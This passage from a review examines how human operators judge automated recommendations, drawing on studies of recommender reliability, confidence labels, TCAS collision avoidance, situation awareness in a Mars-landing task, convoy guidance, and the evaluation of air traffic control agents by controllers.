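The evidence for this drop from 76 to 65 percent is weak. Across both levels of transparency, reliability had no significant effect on correct rejections (p = .11), and its effect did not differ significantly between the two levels (p = .12). Only a preplanned comparison within the high-transparency groups was significant. Its reported p value of .02 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .04. The more reliable Recommender also gave each person at most 12 pieces of wrong advice in 120 missions, so a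 single decision could change someone's score by 8 percentage points or more.

The drop, if real, is surprising because high transparency makes checking easier, so the expected-value account predicts more checking. People may have used the easier display to save time instead. They made correct decisions fastest when both transparency and reliability were high.

Gegoff and colleagues could not tell whether people had ignored the display or misunderstood it. Besides eye tracking, the researchers suggest hiding parts of the display until the participant uncovers them. This would record what each person chose to look at, but not whether they understood it.

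#### Looking just as carefully but rejecting less

People may also have looked just as carefully and understood just as much, but needed stronger evidence before they rejected advice from a reliable system. This can be a rational response. If both errors do equal harm, the response bias that gives the most correct decisions is

c* = −ln[r / (1 − r)] / d′.

An operator with a sensitivity d′ of 2 makes the fewest errors with a criterion c of −0.31 when the system is right 65 percent of the time, and rejects about three-quarters of the wrong advice. When the system is right 90 percent of the time, the best c is −1.10, and the operator rejects only about 46 percent of the wrong advice, despite being just as able to tell right advice from wrong. They then make about 7 errors per 100 recommendations. If they kept c at −0.31, they would make about 11, more than the 10 they would make by accepting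 everything.

The drop from 76 to 65 percent is much smaller than this, so people could have rejected wrong advice less often without looking any less carefully. The hit rate doesn't help settle the question, because the usual d′ can't be calculated with that experiment's stricter definition of a hit.

### Telling people how confident the system is

A system that is reliable on average may be able to identify which of its recommendations are doubtful. Tatasciore and colleagues showed 67 participants recommendations labelled to show whether the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The participants had learned that these labels meant 60 and 90 percent confidence, and the advice was right exactly that often. Each block of 100 missions contained 50 with each label.

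| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | .87 | .91 |
| Wrong advice rejected | .74 | .64 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
| Correct decisions in 50 missions | About 41 | About 44 |
| Correct decisions from always accepting | 30 | 45 |

Participants who saw the labels accepted advice labelled highly confident more readily, whether it was right or wrong, but they were no better at telling right advice from wrong with one label than with the other. Their sensitivity, trust and decision times were almost the same as those of the 64 participants who saw no labels.

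Tatasciore and colleagues expected the lower confidence label to prompt people to study the Recommender's reasoning more closely, which should have helped them most when they could see all of it. The researchers found no such effect. People took 1.7 seconds longer over advice labelled less confident but did not judge it significantly more accurately. The extra time may reflect hesitation, or a closer look that didn't help.

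#### Did people trust the highly confident advice too much?

If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice do equal harm, people may have trusted the Recommender too little when it was highly confident, even though they rejected less of its wrong advice then. They made slightly fewer correct decisions on those missions than they would have by always choosing Plan A. The earlier formula, applied to their acceptance and rejection rates, gives a break-even reliability of about 88 percent, and this advice was right 90 percent of the time.

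The formula for the best response bias leads to the same conclusion. On the less confident missions, people's c of −0.23 was almost exactly the best value, −0.22. On the highly confident missions, the best value was about −1.22, but people's c was only −0.53. Their caution might make sense if accepting wrong advice did more harm than rejecting correct advice, but then they should also have been more cautious on the other missions.

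On highly confident missions, greater transparency raised the reliability up to which it was worth judging each case. This break-even point was about 85 percent with low transparency and just over 90 percent with high transparency, mainly because people who saw more of the reasoning rejected correct advice less often.

#### Why the labels did not improve results

Tatasciore and colleagues think the effects of the two labels roughly cancelled out because each appeared equally often. Participants also had little to gain from adjusting to the labels. By a rough calculation, someone with their sensitivity who adjusted c perfectly to each label would make fewer than two extra correct decisions per 100 missions, compared with someone who used the best single c throughout.

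Confidence information had more effect on the pilots in an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. They argued that operators who know only a system's overall reliability struggle to decide whether to follow its advice in a particular case, and tested whether constantly updated confidence information would help. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the pilots had to deal with ice forming on the aircraft in flight, and some saw a graph of the system's current confidence. Those pilots were less prone to automation bias than the ones who knew only the overall reliability.

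In that study, the advice was right 89 percent of the time when confidence was high but only 25 percent when it was low. If there are two options and high and low confidence are equally common, a pilot who accepts every high-confidence recommendation and rejects every low-confidence one will be right 82 percent of the time without checking anything, compared with 57 percent for a pilot who sees no confidence information and accepts everything. In the vehicle experiment, even the less confident advice was right more often than not, so someone who never checked would have done best to accept all of it, with or without the confidence labels.

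Some of the pilots said they always disagreed with low-confidence advice. That was a good general rule, but it meant rejecting all the low-confidence advice that was right. They had gone from trusting the system as a whole to trusting its confidence display, and they still weren't judging each recommendation individually.

Confidence information may also be more useful when people are busy. Tatasciore and colleagues cite studies in which people who had a second task to do at the same time performed better with graded warnings, such as "potentially too high" and "too high", than with simple on-off alarms. Someone who has no time to check every alarm can use the grades to decide which to check first.

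A system's confidence rating can also be wrong, particularly when the system lacks information. A drone planner with no weather data may give a high rating to a route through a storm, because the route scores well on everything the planner can calculate. The operator would then be less likely to check the route when a check is most needed. An operator should therefore skip a check because of a high rating only if the system has the facts that the check would cover.

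### When operators should follow advice without judging it

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) gives pilots advice they are supposed to follow at once. It is the last protection against a collision when air traffic control and other measures have failed, and it mostly operates in the final minute before a possible impact. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works.

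TCAS projects both aircraft forward at their present speed and direction. If they will soon come too close, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent and picks the direction that gives more vertical distance between the aircraft. It then chooses the mildest manoeuvre in that direction that will keep them far enough apart. Pilots call the resulting instruction a resolution advisory. In one example, the pilot needs 400 feet of vertical separation, and TCAS advises a descent of 1,500 feet a minute.

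If both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. The first unit to pick a direction sends the other a message such as "Do Not Descend". According to Katz and colleagues, simulations suggest that TCAS reduces the risk of collision about 8-fold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and both crews respond.

#### The Überlingen collision

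In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. The pilots of one had followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory. Katz and colleagues say that TCAS contributed to the accident because its fixed rules can lead to bad outcomes when people do not behave as its calculations assume.

Conflicting instructions are dangerous because one crew can make the other crew's advice wrong by overruling their own. For example, TCAS might tell one crew to climb and the other to descend, while a controller tells the first crew to descend. If the first crew follows the controller and the second follows TCAS, both aircraft descend, because the second crew's advisory was right only as long as the first crew climbed.

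*AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) treats the accident as support for the rule that pilots must always follow a TCAS resolution advisory over a controller's instruction. A second source of information normally helps an operator judge advice. Here, a controller who doesn't know which directions the TCAS units on the two aircraft have chosen can give a reasonable instruction that undoes their coordination. Asking pilots to weigh the advisory against the controller's instruction would bring back the conflict that the rule is meant to prevent.

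#### What justifies trust here

Pilots have no time for a useful check. TCAS is designed for pilots to respond within five seconds, so a pilot who spends ten seconds confirming a good advisory may no longer be able to carry it out safely. In the earlier formula, this delay makes the penalty for checking very high. Pilots also can't tell from their own view of the traffic what the other crew's system has advised.

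The balance of harm also differs. An unnecessary climb or descent is usually a minor disruption, while ignoring a necessary one can be fatal. Suppose most wrong advisories are just unnecessary, and rejecting a right one does ten times as much harm as following a wrong one, so m is 0.1. Even if checking took no time or effort, the check from the earlier example would then be worthwhile only if fewer than about 58 percent of the advisories were right.

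Engineers and regulators also do much of the judging when they test collision avoidance systems in simulated encounters and real flights before approving them. For TCAS and its successor, ACAS X, researchers used radar data to model how aircraft behave near one another, including nine months of recordings covering much of the continental United States. Such tests can show whether pilots do better by always following the system than by deciding for themselves, though they can't show that a particular advisory is right.

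This justification also requires that the system give no advice when that advice is likely to be unreliable. TCAS issues no resolution advisory when its estimate of the other aircraft's path is very uncertain, and Garib and colleagues note that designers suppress these advisories at low altitudes. Pilots therefore don't have to identify these cases themselves.

Unnecessary advisories can still undermine the rule. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS began to produce too many of them as traffic grew, especially near busy airports. If pilots learn that many advisories are unnecessary, the expected-value account predicts that they will start to question advisories, including necessary ones. ACAS X is designed to reduce this problem by choosing the action with the lowest expected cost, with a large penalty for a collision and smaller penalties for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

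The reasons for obeying TCAS do not apply to every urgent recommendation. When a controller receives a proposed turn two minutes before a conflict, the controller is directing both aircraft and may have time to check the turn against the map.

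## Does knowing the situation help more than an explanation of the advice?

A controller can check a proposed turn against the map only if they have a map and know the traffic on it. Designers can help operators judge a recommendation by explaining it, for example by showing that the planner chose drone A for its shorter flight time. They can also give operators the facts of the case, such as the weather along both routes, so that operators can form their own view. The vehicle-selection experiments compared explanations but gave every participant the same map, so they don't show how much the map helped.

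### Facts about the landing site

*Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, a 2022 paper by Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh of the Georgia Institute of Technology, reports an experiment that varied the facts directly. Ninety people played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars. In each of ten missions, a program called the AI Mission Computer proposed a path for landing a probe, and six charts showed features such as speed, heating and deceleration. Participants first decided whether to execute or abort the landing, then saw the computer's recommendation and made a final decision. They had no time limit.

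Some participants started with the charts. The others first saw three screens about conditions at Mars, which covered the navigation satellites, dust storms and the angle at which the craft would enter the atmosphere. They had to say whether conditions were risky or safe, and some also answered a question about each screen.

The computer's recommendation was always right, so any choice that matched it was correct. Before people saw the recommendation, the choices of those without the extra facts typically matched it in 60 to 85 percent of missions, compared with 80 to 95 percent for those with the facts (p = .0001). The facts therefore improved people's own judgement. But final agreement was about 90 percent in every group, because people without the facts changed their answers to follow the advice. Srivastava and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, but the term fits poorly because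 these people were replacing wrong answers with right ones.

The second phase of *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), with 90 participants, was a better test because the computer was right in only 60 percent of missions. Participants did not know that it failed in particular weather conditions. The more they knew about conditions at Mars, the less often their final decision agreed with wrong advice (p < .001). Agreement with wrong advice fell towards 40 percent, while agreement with right advice rose towards 100 percent. Trust in the computer did not change significantly.

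People with the facts rejected wrong advice more often, an improvement that most of the vehicle-selection experiments did not show, but they still accepted roughly two in five wrong recommendations. The facts were also unusually useful in this experiment. The computer failed in certain weather, and one of the three screens showed the weather. After participants judged the conditions, the computer gave its own assessment of them, which was always correct. A participant could therefore learn that conditions were risky and then see the same computer recommend a landing. The researchers say they designed the errors so that novices could detect them.

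The facts may also have helped by keeping people from making the computer's mistakes themselves. Before they saw any recommendation, people without the facts agreed with the computer in about 60 to 75 percent of missions. Someone who made no mistakes would have agreed in 60 percent, so anyone above that must have drawn some of the same wrong conclusions from the charts. Some of their agreement with wrong advice therefore didn't come from relying on it. People with the facts initially agreed in 55 to 70 percent of missions, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .21).

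### Facts compared with explanations

In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, Srivastava and Feigh (2024) used the same task to compare facts with explanations. They analysed data from 180 people working with the computer that was right 60 percent of the time. One group received the facts, one an explanation, one both, and one neither. The explanation was a single sentence that came with the recommendation and cited two or three of the charts.

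People given neither facts about the situation nor an explanation of the advice made the right final decision about 70 percent of the time. Those given one or both were right about 80 percent of the time, with no significant differences among the three groups. Facts therefore helped about as much as an explanation, and having both added no measurable benefit.

If people with the facts rejected 60 percent of the wrong advice and were right 80 percent of the time overall, they must have accepted about 93 percent of the right advice. These approximate figures give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.7.

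The explanations may have been easier to judge than those of a real system. When the computer was wrong, its explanation cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted its recommendation, so anyone who looked them up could see that the reasons were weak. An explanation that cited only the charts supporting a wrong recommendation would have been a harder test.

Srivastava and Feigh still prefer facts, arguing that they reduce over-reliance. People who had only an explanation changed their first decision to match the computer slightly more often than people who had the facts. But the facts group had the facts before their first decision, while the explanation group decided without either aid and saw the explanation afterward, so they probably had more mistakes to correct. Since both groups ended up equally accurate, the extra changes don't show that the explanation group relied on the computer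 too much.

The statistical evidence for this difference is also weak. The researchers report p < .0001 for a test across all four groups, but their F value (3.469) corresponds to a p of about .02. They report no direct comparison between facts and explanations on this measure.

*Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* (2024), the journal version of the two-phase study, also claims that the facts helped participants pinpoint the limits of the computer's abilities. But Srivastava and Feigh do not describe asking participants when the computer failed, and participants received no feedback during the ten missions. Participants may have rejected more wrong advice because they noticed when the computer tended to fail, or because they judged each landing separately.

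Srivastava and Feigh also reused earlier data for the groups given neither aid or only the facts, and collected new data only for the groups given explanations. Small differences between the earlier and newer groups could therefore reflect who took part and when.

### More facts can lead to more wrong rejections

The convoy experiment in Bhaskara's review was the first of two, which together make facts seem less helpful. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports both. An agent called RoboLeader helped participants guide a convoy of three vehicles. Whenever the convoy approached a possible hazard, RoboLeader recommended leaving the planned route, and the participant accepted or rejected the change. Twelve of its 18 recommendations were right. Meanwhile, participants watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions about the situation.

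Each experiment had 60 participants, divided equally among three displays. The displays showed RoboLeader's advice without reasons, with reasons, or with reasons and how long ago it had received each report. Icons on the map showed hazards only on the planned route in the first experiment, and on both the planned and alternative routes in the second. In both experiments, a commander sent messages about whether a suspected hazard was real or had cleared.

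In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) concludes that fuller information led to more rejections regardless of what the agent explained. The table shows what kind of rejections these were. Its last two columns give sensitivity and response bias, calculated from the group averages.

| RoboLeader's explanation | Hazards shown on | Wrong advice accepted, of 6 | Right advice rejected, of 12 | Correct decisions, of 18 | d′ | c |
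|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Planned route | 3.25 | 0.75 | 14.1 | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| None | Both routes | 0.98 | 3.75 | 13.2 | 1.5 | +0.2 |
| Reasons | Planned route | 1.15 | 0.93 | 15.9 | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| Reasons | Both routes | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.3 | 1.5 | +0.3 |
| Reasons and their age | Planned route | 2.65 | 0.34 | 14.7 | 2.1 | −0.9 |
| Reasons and their age | Both routes | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.4 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

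People who saw both routes rejected more recommendations than people who saw one, but most of the extra rejections were mistakes. When RoboLeader gave no reasons, they rejected about 5.3 more recommendations, of which 2.3 were wrong and 3.0 were right. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, hardly changed, while their response bias moved from accepting advice to rejecting it. When RoboLeader gave its reasons, they rejected about 3.1 more recommendations, of which 2.9 were right.

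Whether this is a loss again depends on how much harm each error does. Without reasons, the trade was worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation did more than about 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may well be true on a road with explosives. With reasons, the trade was worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation did more than 11 times as much harm.

People who saw both routes understood the situation better in one respect. When RoboLeader gave no reasons, their average score on questions about the meaning of events rose from 10.9 to 14.8. Their trust in the agent fell from 58.6 to 51.0 on the trust questionnaire. However, they were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

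Wright and colleagues suspect that the second experiment gave people more reasons to reject the advice than to accept it. The map showed one piece of information about the planned route and two about the alternative. In the first experiment, participants had also learned that the alternative was at least as safe as the planned route. The experiments also had different participants, and in the second, RoboLeader's reasons included how heavily it had weighted each hazard. The comparison therefore shows only the effect of these particular facts, and a map with balanced information about the two routes might have had a different effect.

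Reasons helped most when people saw only one route, raising their score from 14.1 to 15.9, the best in either experiment. The commander's messages may explain this. If RoboLeader gave dense fog as its reason and the commander had reported that the fog was gone, the participant knew which fact to compare with the reason. So facts and explanations can complement each other, although people in the Mars task who had both did no better than people who had only one.

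#### Information that people don't know how to use

Bhaskara's review noted that the benefit of reasons shrank when people also saw the age of each report. By the rough calculation in the table, sensitivity fell only a little among people who saw one route, but they became much more willing to accept advice. Wright and colleagues call this complacency. They had told participants what the times meant but not how to take them into account, so someone who read that a fog report was four hours old would still have to guess how long fog lasts.

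The evidence is weaker for people who saw both routes. Their wrong acceptances rose from 0.90 to 1.50, which was not a significant increase. The researchers also took short decision times as a sign of complacency, but their accounts give different times. Wright reports that this group averaged 12.4 seconds for wrong acceptances. The comparison in the later Army report gives 15.7 seconds, which is longer than the 12.9 seconds for correct rejections.

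### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

The two tasks also differed in when people formed a view. In the Mars task, participants had to enter a decision before they saw the computer's recommendation. In the convoy task, RoboLeader made its recommendation as the hazard approached, and participants responded to it directly. This difference might help explain why facts improved decisions in one task but not the other, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

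Srivastava and colleagues present the order of information as the core of their technique, but they did not vary it. Everyone who received the facts saw them first, and all participants made a decision before seeing the recommendation. The experiment therefore shows the effect of having the facts. To measure the effect of order, researchers would have to give all participants the same facts and show half the participants the recommendation first.

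Deciding before seeing the advice could help or hurt. People who see a recommendation first may look mainly for facts that support it, as the flight-planning study by Smith, McCoy and Layton suggests, but people who have already committed to an answer may defend it against good advice. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed predictions about defendants and found that deciding first brought people closer to the right amount of reliance on the advice but did not help them pick the right cases to rely on it.

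Removing the recommendation is a stronger test of how it affects people's attention to the facts. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), from the University of Western Australia, had each participant choose vehicles both with and without recommendations. The system gave one group no additional information, one a medium amount and one a high amount. Both the recommendations and the information were sometimes inaccurate.

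People chose the right vehicle more often and faster when they had recommendations. The earlier experiments had left this question open, because results from their practice missions suggested that advice might barely help. But recommendations also made people worse at telling whether the system's information was accurate. The researchers suggest that people examine information more closely without a recommendation, perhaps because they expect to gain more from the information.

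These results are compatible because noticing a false number and choosing a vehicle are different tasks. On average, seeing the recommendation helped operators choose a vehicle. But it also made false numbers harder to notice, which matters when an operator has to correct the system's data or decide whether to use the system on the next mission.

Additional information helped people decide faster whether or not they had recommendations, but it significantly improved their choice of vehicle only when they did. So closer scrutiny did not help people use the extra information to make better choices. However, that information came from the system itself and was sometimes wrong, so it was more like the planner's own list of reasons than a second source of facts.

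### What an independent view adds

An operator who has their own view of the case can compare it with the advice. If the two differ, at least one is wrong, so the operator has a reason to look again. Without such a view, the operator finds every recommendation equally plausible unless its reasons look odd.

A simple model shows how much this can add. Suppose there are two options, the operator's own view is right in a share a of cases, and the system is right in a share r. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree in a share

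D = a(1 − r) + r(1 − a)

of cases, and the system is right in r(1 − a)/D of those disagreements. The table assumes that the operator alone is right 80 percent of the time. The last column assumes that a second look settles 90 percent of disagreements correctly.

| System's reliability | Cases with a disagreement | System right when they disagree | Accuracy if the operator keeps their own view | Accuracy after a second look |
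|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 44% | 27% | 80% | 88% |
| 80% | 32% | 50% | 80% | 93% |
| 95% | 23% | 83% | 80% | 97% |

An operator who always keeps their own view, or always accepts the system's advice, gains nothing from having both. The gain comes from what the operator does after noticing a disagreement. If the system is 95 percent reliable, an operator who takes a second look has to be right in more than 83 percent of disagreements to do better than always accepting the advice.

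The convoy participants seem to have had trouble with this step. When they saw both routes but no reasons, they spent an average of 13.3 seconds on correct recommendations they rejected and 9.9 seconds on those they accepted. The extra time suggests they hesitated or looked again before reaching the wrong conclusion. The additional icons gave them something to compare with the advice but didn't show them how to weigh one hazard against another.

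In the Mars task, the last step was easier. The screens led to a single verdict, risky or safe, and the computer confirmed the correct one. Participants also had to pass a practice test, which in the 2024 comparison required five correct decisions out of six. They probably also needed the computer less. In the experiment with the perfect computer, people with the facts were right in 80 to 95 percent of missions before seeing its advice. If they judged about as well in the later phase, they could have reached 80 percent by ignoring a computer that was right only 60 percent of the time. No group worked without the computer, so the experiments don't show whether comparing their view with the computer's gave better results than their own judgment alone.

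The model also assumes that the operator and the system make different mistakes. The designers of the Mars task chose facts that the computer itself used. An operator can use such facts to spot a bad conclusion drawn from good data, which is how this computer failed, but not to spot a gap in the data.

### The price of forming a view

An operator has to form a view before knowing whether it will differ from the advice, so they spend time on this in every case. Convoy participants who saw both routes took about 3 to 5 seconds longer per decision than those who saw one. They did not report a higher workload, and they found about as many threats on the camera feeds.

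In the second phase of the Mars task, people with the facts reported more mental effort. In the 2024 comparison, facts and explanations raised mental demand by similar amounts, and frustration did not differ significantly. The facts also added time, but most of the increase came when the researchers made people rate each of the six charts. The times are doubtful because Srivastava and Feigh report about 3 seconds per mission for people with neither aid, which is hardly enough time to read six charts.

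When the computer was always right, this effort did not measurably improve final decisions. An organisation can't know in advance that its system will never fail, but it can ask how often an operator's own view would change the outcome.

#### When the system knows more

The case for giving the operator an independent view of the situation is weakest when that view shows only part of the information the system uses. Suppose a drone planning system has wind data for every altitude, while the operator's map shows only storms. The operator sees a small storm on the recommended route and none on the other, so they prefer the other. The recommendation may still be correct, because the other route may have a headwind that the map doesn't show. More facts about storms would make the operator more confident without making them right more often.

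An explanation can help here because it can supply information the operator lacks. If the planner lists a 40-knot headwind on the other route, the operator can reconsider. They still have to trust the wind figure or find another source for it.

But a system that knows more overall can lack the one fact that decides the case. In the first convoy experiment, participants knew almost nothing about the alternative route, and they didn't need to know more once the commander had reported that the hazard on the planned route was gone.

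## How do air traffic controllers decide whether an AI agent's proposal is a good one?

Most experiments on judging advice have used novices, who first had to learn what a good solution looks like. Air traffic controllers have firm views on this from years of training and work. Their experience helps them find faults in an AI system's proposal, but it can lead them to reject a sound proposal because they would have solved the problem differently.

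Project Bluebird is a British research partnership between the air traffic control company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. It is developing AI agents that could propose clearances, which are instructions to change an aircraft's heading or level. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes how controllers reacted as they watched two of these agents direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules, while Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient plans. The controllers thought aloud, and the researchers analysed their comments.

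### Checking the agent's reasons and plans

For a selected aircraft, the display highlighted the other traffic that limited how it could fly safely and efficiently. It also listed the agent's recent clearances and, for Falcon, drew the planned paths. The researchers chose these features after talking with controllers, who think about traffic in similar terms.

Procter and colleagues define explainability and interpretability in their own way. Explainability concerns how an agent makes a decision, and interpretability concerns why. They studied explainability by asking whether the agent had correctly picked the relevant aircraft, and interpretability by asking whether its clearances made sense given those aircraft. In the SAT model, both would count as transparency, because the controllers saw the information while the agent was working.

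In one session, Hawk marked the aircraft TomJet as relevant because a faster aircraft was catching up with it. The controllers saw that the other aircraft was only 12 knots faster and concluded that TomJet had never really mattered. At that rate, the gap shrinks by one nautical mile every five minutes. If the faster aircraft starts 10 miles behind, it needs 25 minutes to reach the 5-mile minimum. At 450 knots it crosses a 100-mile sector in about 13 minutes, so both aircraft would be in another controller's airspace before the gap became a problem.

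The display showed which aircraft Hawk had taken into account, so the controllers could work out why it was too cautious. If they had seen only a clearance, they might have noticed a needless restriction without knowing its cause.

Falcon gave the controllers more to check. It first looks for the most efficient plan for an aircraft entering the sector and identifies the traffic in the way. It then adds the traffic relevant to those aircraft and plans for the whole group at once. The controllers appreciated seeing complete plans but found Falcon harder to interpret than Hawk. One said that Falcon also showed its plans for all the other flights, which was a lot to take in.

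The way Falcon plans helps explain the difficulty. Suppose aircraft A is in conflict with B, and B with C. A turn for A may make sense only because it leaves B room to avoid C, so a controller who looks only at A and B won't see the reason for it. The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly, because n aircraft form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for three aircraft and 15 for six.

Hawk was easier to follow, but it doesn't plan beyond the next clearance. Controllers had to infer from the clearances it had already issued whether its behaviour amounted to a sensible plan.

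These findings are preliminary and qualitative. Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part, and they did not compare their displays with one that left out the relevant aircraft and plans. Experienced controllers might have noticed some of the same faults on an ordinary radar screen. The controllers in the study were also watching traffic rather than directing it, so they had more attention to spare than they would at work.

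### Safe traffic, poor controlling

Hawk's behaviour was usually easy to interpret, but one decision confused the controllers. It kept assigning headings to a flight called AKK8, whose pilots could have gone back to navigating their planned route themselves. The controllers called this over-controlling, though they did not complain that it was dangerous, and said they did not understand why Hawk was still doing it.

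A competent controller has aims beyond keeping aircraft apart. *Trustworthy AI* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2025), an observational study of UK controllers, describes two aims that come after safety. Orderliness means giving as few instructions as possible, which saves work for controllers and pilots. Expeditiousness means getting aircraft through the sector quickly. Giving aircraft AKK8 needless headings makes the traffic less orderly, even if no other aircraft comes near it.

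Controllers also consider more than the distance between aircraft when they judge safety. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested Hawk and Falcon on exercises from NATS's basic course for trainees. The course requires at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet between aircraft, and teaches trainees to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller never gives another.

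Suppose one aircraft is climbing towards the level of another, and an agent plans to turn the climbing aircraft away in two minutes. If the radio fails before then, the two may collide. A controller who clears the climbing aircraft only to a level 1,000 feet below the other has ensured separation, because no further instruction is needed. Both methods may leave the aircraft equally far apart, so the outcome alone doesn't show which was better.

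The college's assessors criticised both agents for not always ensuring separation between aircraft. No aircraft lost separation in Falcon's exercises, but Falcon had not ensured it in several situations. Hawk also kept all the aircraft apart, but the assessors noted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation.

Each agent completed three half-hour exercises in January 2025. The developers then revised Hawk and had it reassessed in August. The table shows the final grades. "Coordination" means handing aircraft to the next sector as agreed.

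| Agent and date | Skills graded satisfactory | Skills graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January | None | All four |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Falcon did well at coordination because its designers made the agreed exit conditions a constraint on every plan. They had not managed to express the other parts of good controlling as constraints. Carvell and colleagues say that Falcon's solutions matched the taught techniques less closely because it tended to produce highly optimised paths rather than orderly, repeatable behaviour. Hawk's rules came partly from interviews with experts, so its methods looked more familiar.

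The controllers who watched the agents also judged them by professional standards, and their trust followed from those judgements. One controller reported becoming more negative about an agent each time it failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. An agent can therefore be transparent and keep aircraft apart without earning a controller's trust. In this case, transparency gives controllers the evidence to calibrate their trust, whether it turns out high or low.

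### Do experts share a standard?

If a proposal has to meet professional standards, it matters whether professionals agree on them. To test whether they do, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven college instructors independently grade the same 19 exercises, each about half an hour long. Some exercises showed human trainees controlling the traffic, and others showed the agents. The instructors graded each skill on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved".

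Two statistics describe how similarly the instructors ranked the performances. Spearman's rho compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Its average across pairs of instructors was 0.59. Kendall's W compares all the rankings at once and was 0.64. The two figures are nearly the same result in different forms. For m raters who all rank the same items,

mean rho = (mW − 1)/(m − 1),

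so with seven raters a W of 0.64 corresponds to a mean rho of about 0.58. If seven instructors ranked at random, W would be about 1/7, or 0.14, on average. The researchers also shuffled the grades many times, and the real figures were clearly higher than the shuffled ones.

Carvell and colleagues call this strong agreement, but individual instructors still differed considerably. A rho of 0.59 means that one instructor's ranking accounts for only about a third of the variation in another's (0.59² ≈ 0.35). An average of several instructors is much more dependable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of an average, the mean of seven ratings would have a reliability of about

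(7 × 0.59)/(1 + 6 × 0.59) = 0.91.

This pattern fits the idea that the instructors share a standard but each apply it somewhat differently. They graded the agents about as consistently as they graded the trainees, so unfamiliar behaviour by a machine did not seem to confuse them. However, the verdict on a proposal depends partly on which controller judges it.

The instructors all work at the same college and teach the same methods, so controllers from different countries might agree less. They also graded half an hour of traffic at a time, and two experts can agree that a whole performance was poor but disagree about whether a particular turn was right.

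### Learning where a tool is dependable

Controllers already work with imperfect tools. The systems used in the UK today predict flight paths and conflicts but don't suggest what to do about them. Procter and Rouncefield observed controllers in two operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also talked to 12 controllers for about an hour each, and to college instructors.

They introduce the term "trust contours" for the boundaries between situations where people trust a tool more and situations where they trust it less. A controller learns where the tool is dependable and where to be careful, rather than trusting it equally in every situation.

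One controller described a tool that showed many potential conflicts whenever the controller wanted an aircraft to climb. At least half were never conflicts, and controllers had to get good at weeding those out. Another said that 90 percent of a tool's output was "spot on", but was now cautious in certain situations after being caught out by them before.

A controller can see from the contours which alerts to check, but still needs the heights, speeds and planned routes of the aircraft concerned to judge which alerts are false.

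Controllers learn the contours partly from one another. They work in watches, which are teams on the same shift pattern, and share tips about which shortcuts to use and which to avoid. One controller said that watches differ in how they use and interpret the same equipment. Sharing tips can quickly spread both useful warnings and mistaken beliefs about a tool. Procter and Rouncefield recorded what controllers said and did, but did not measure how accurate the controllers' contours were.

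Controllers would find an agent like Falcon harder to learn in this way. A controller who has seen hundreds of false alerts about climbing aircraft can recognise the next one, but an agent that plans for many aircraft at once may rarely face the same situation twice. An update could also change the agent's patterns of behaviour overnight. Procter and Rouncefield therefore argue that agents must be transparent enough for controllers to connect the agents' behaviour to the circumstances in which it occurs.

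### Do controllers accept their own solutions?

In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) studied how controllers respond to advice that resembles their own work. Strategic conformance is the degree to which a system's solution, and the way the system appears to reach it, match the person's own. It describes how familiar the advice is to a particular controller, not how good it is.

To vary conformance, or how closely advice matches a controller's own solution, Westin had 16 controllers at Shannon in Ireland solve conflicts in a simulator. The same conflicts came up several times, but the researchers rotated the map and renamed the exit points so that the controllers wouldn't recognise them. Weeks later, the controllers received what they believed was advice from a computer. Half of it was a replay of their own solution, and half was a colleague's different but workable solution to the same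 conflict.

| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 145 of 256 (56.6%) |
| Average time to respond | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

The colleagues' solutions also worked, so controllers seem to have rejected more of them because they were less familiar. They rejected 43 percent of their colleagues' solutions and a quarter of their own, so the mismatch in strategy probably accounts for only about 18 percentage points. Traffic mattered about as much. Controllers accepted 74.6 percent of the advice in busy scenarios and 57.0 percent in quiet ones, and Westin suspects that they evaluated it less thoroughly under time pressure.

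Distrust of computers may not explain why the controllers rejected their own solutions. In a second simulation, five experienced controllers received advice that supposedly came from either a colleague or a machine. They said in questionnaires that they preferred the human adviser, but their decisions to accept or reject advice did not reflect this preference.

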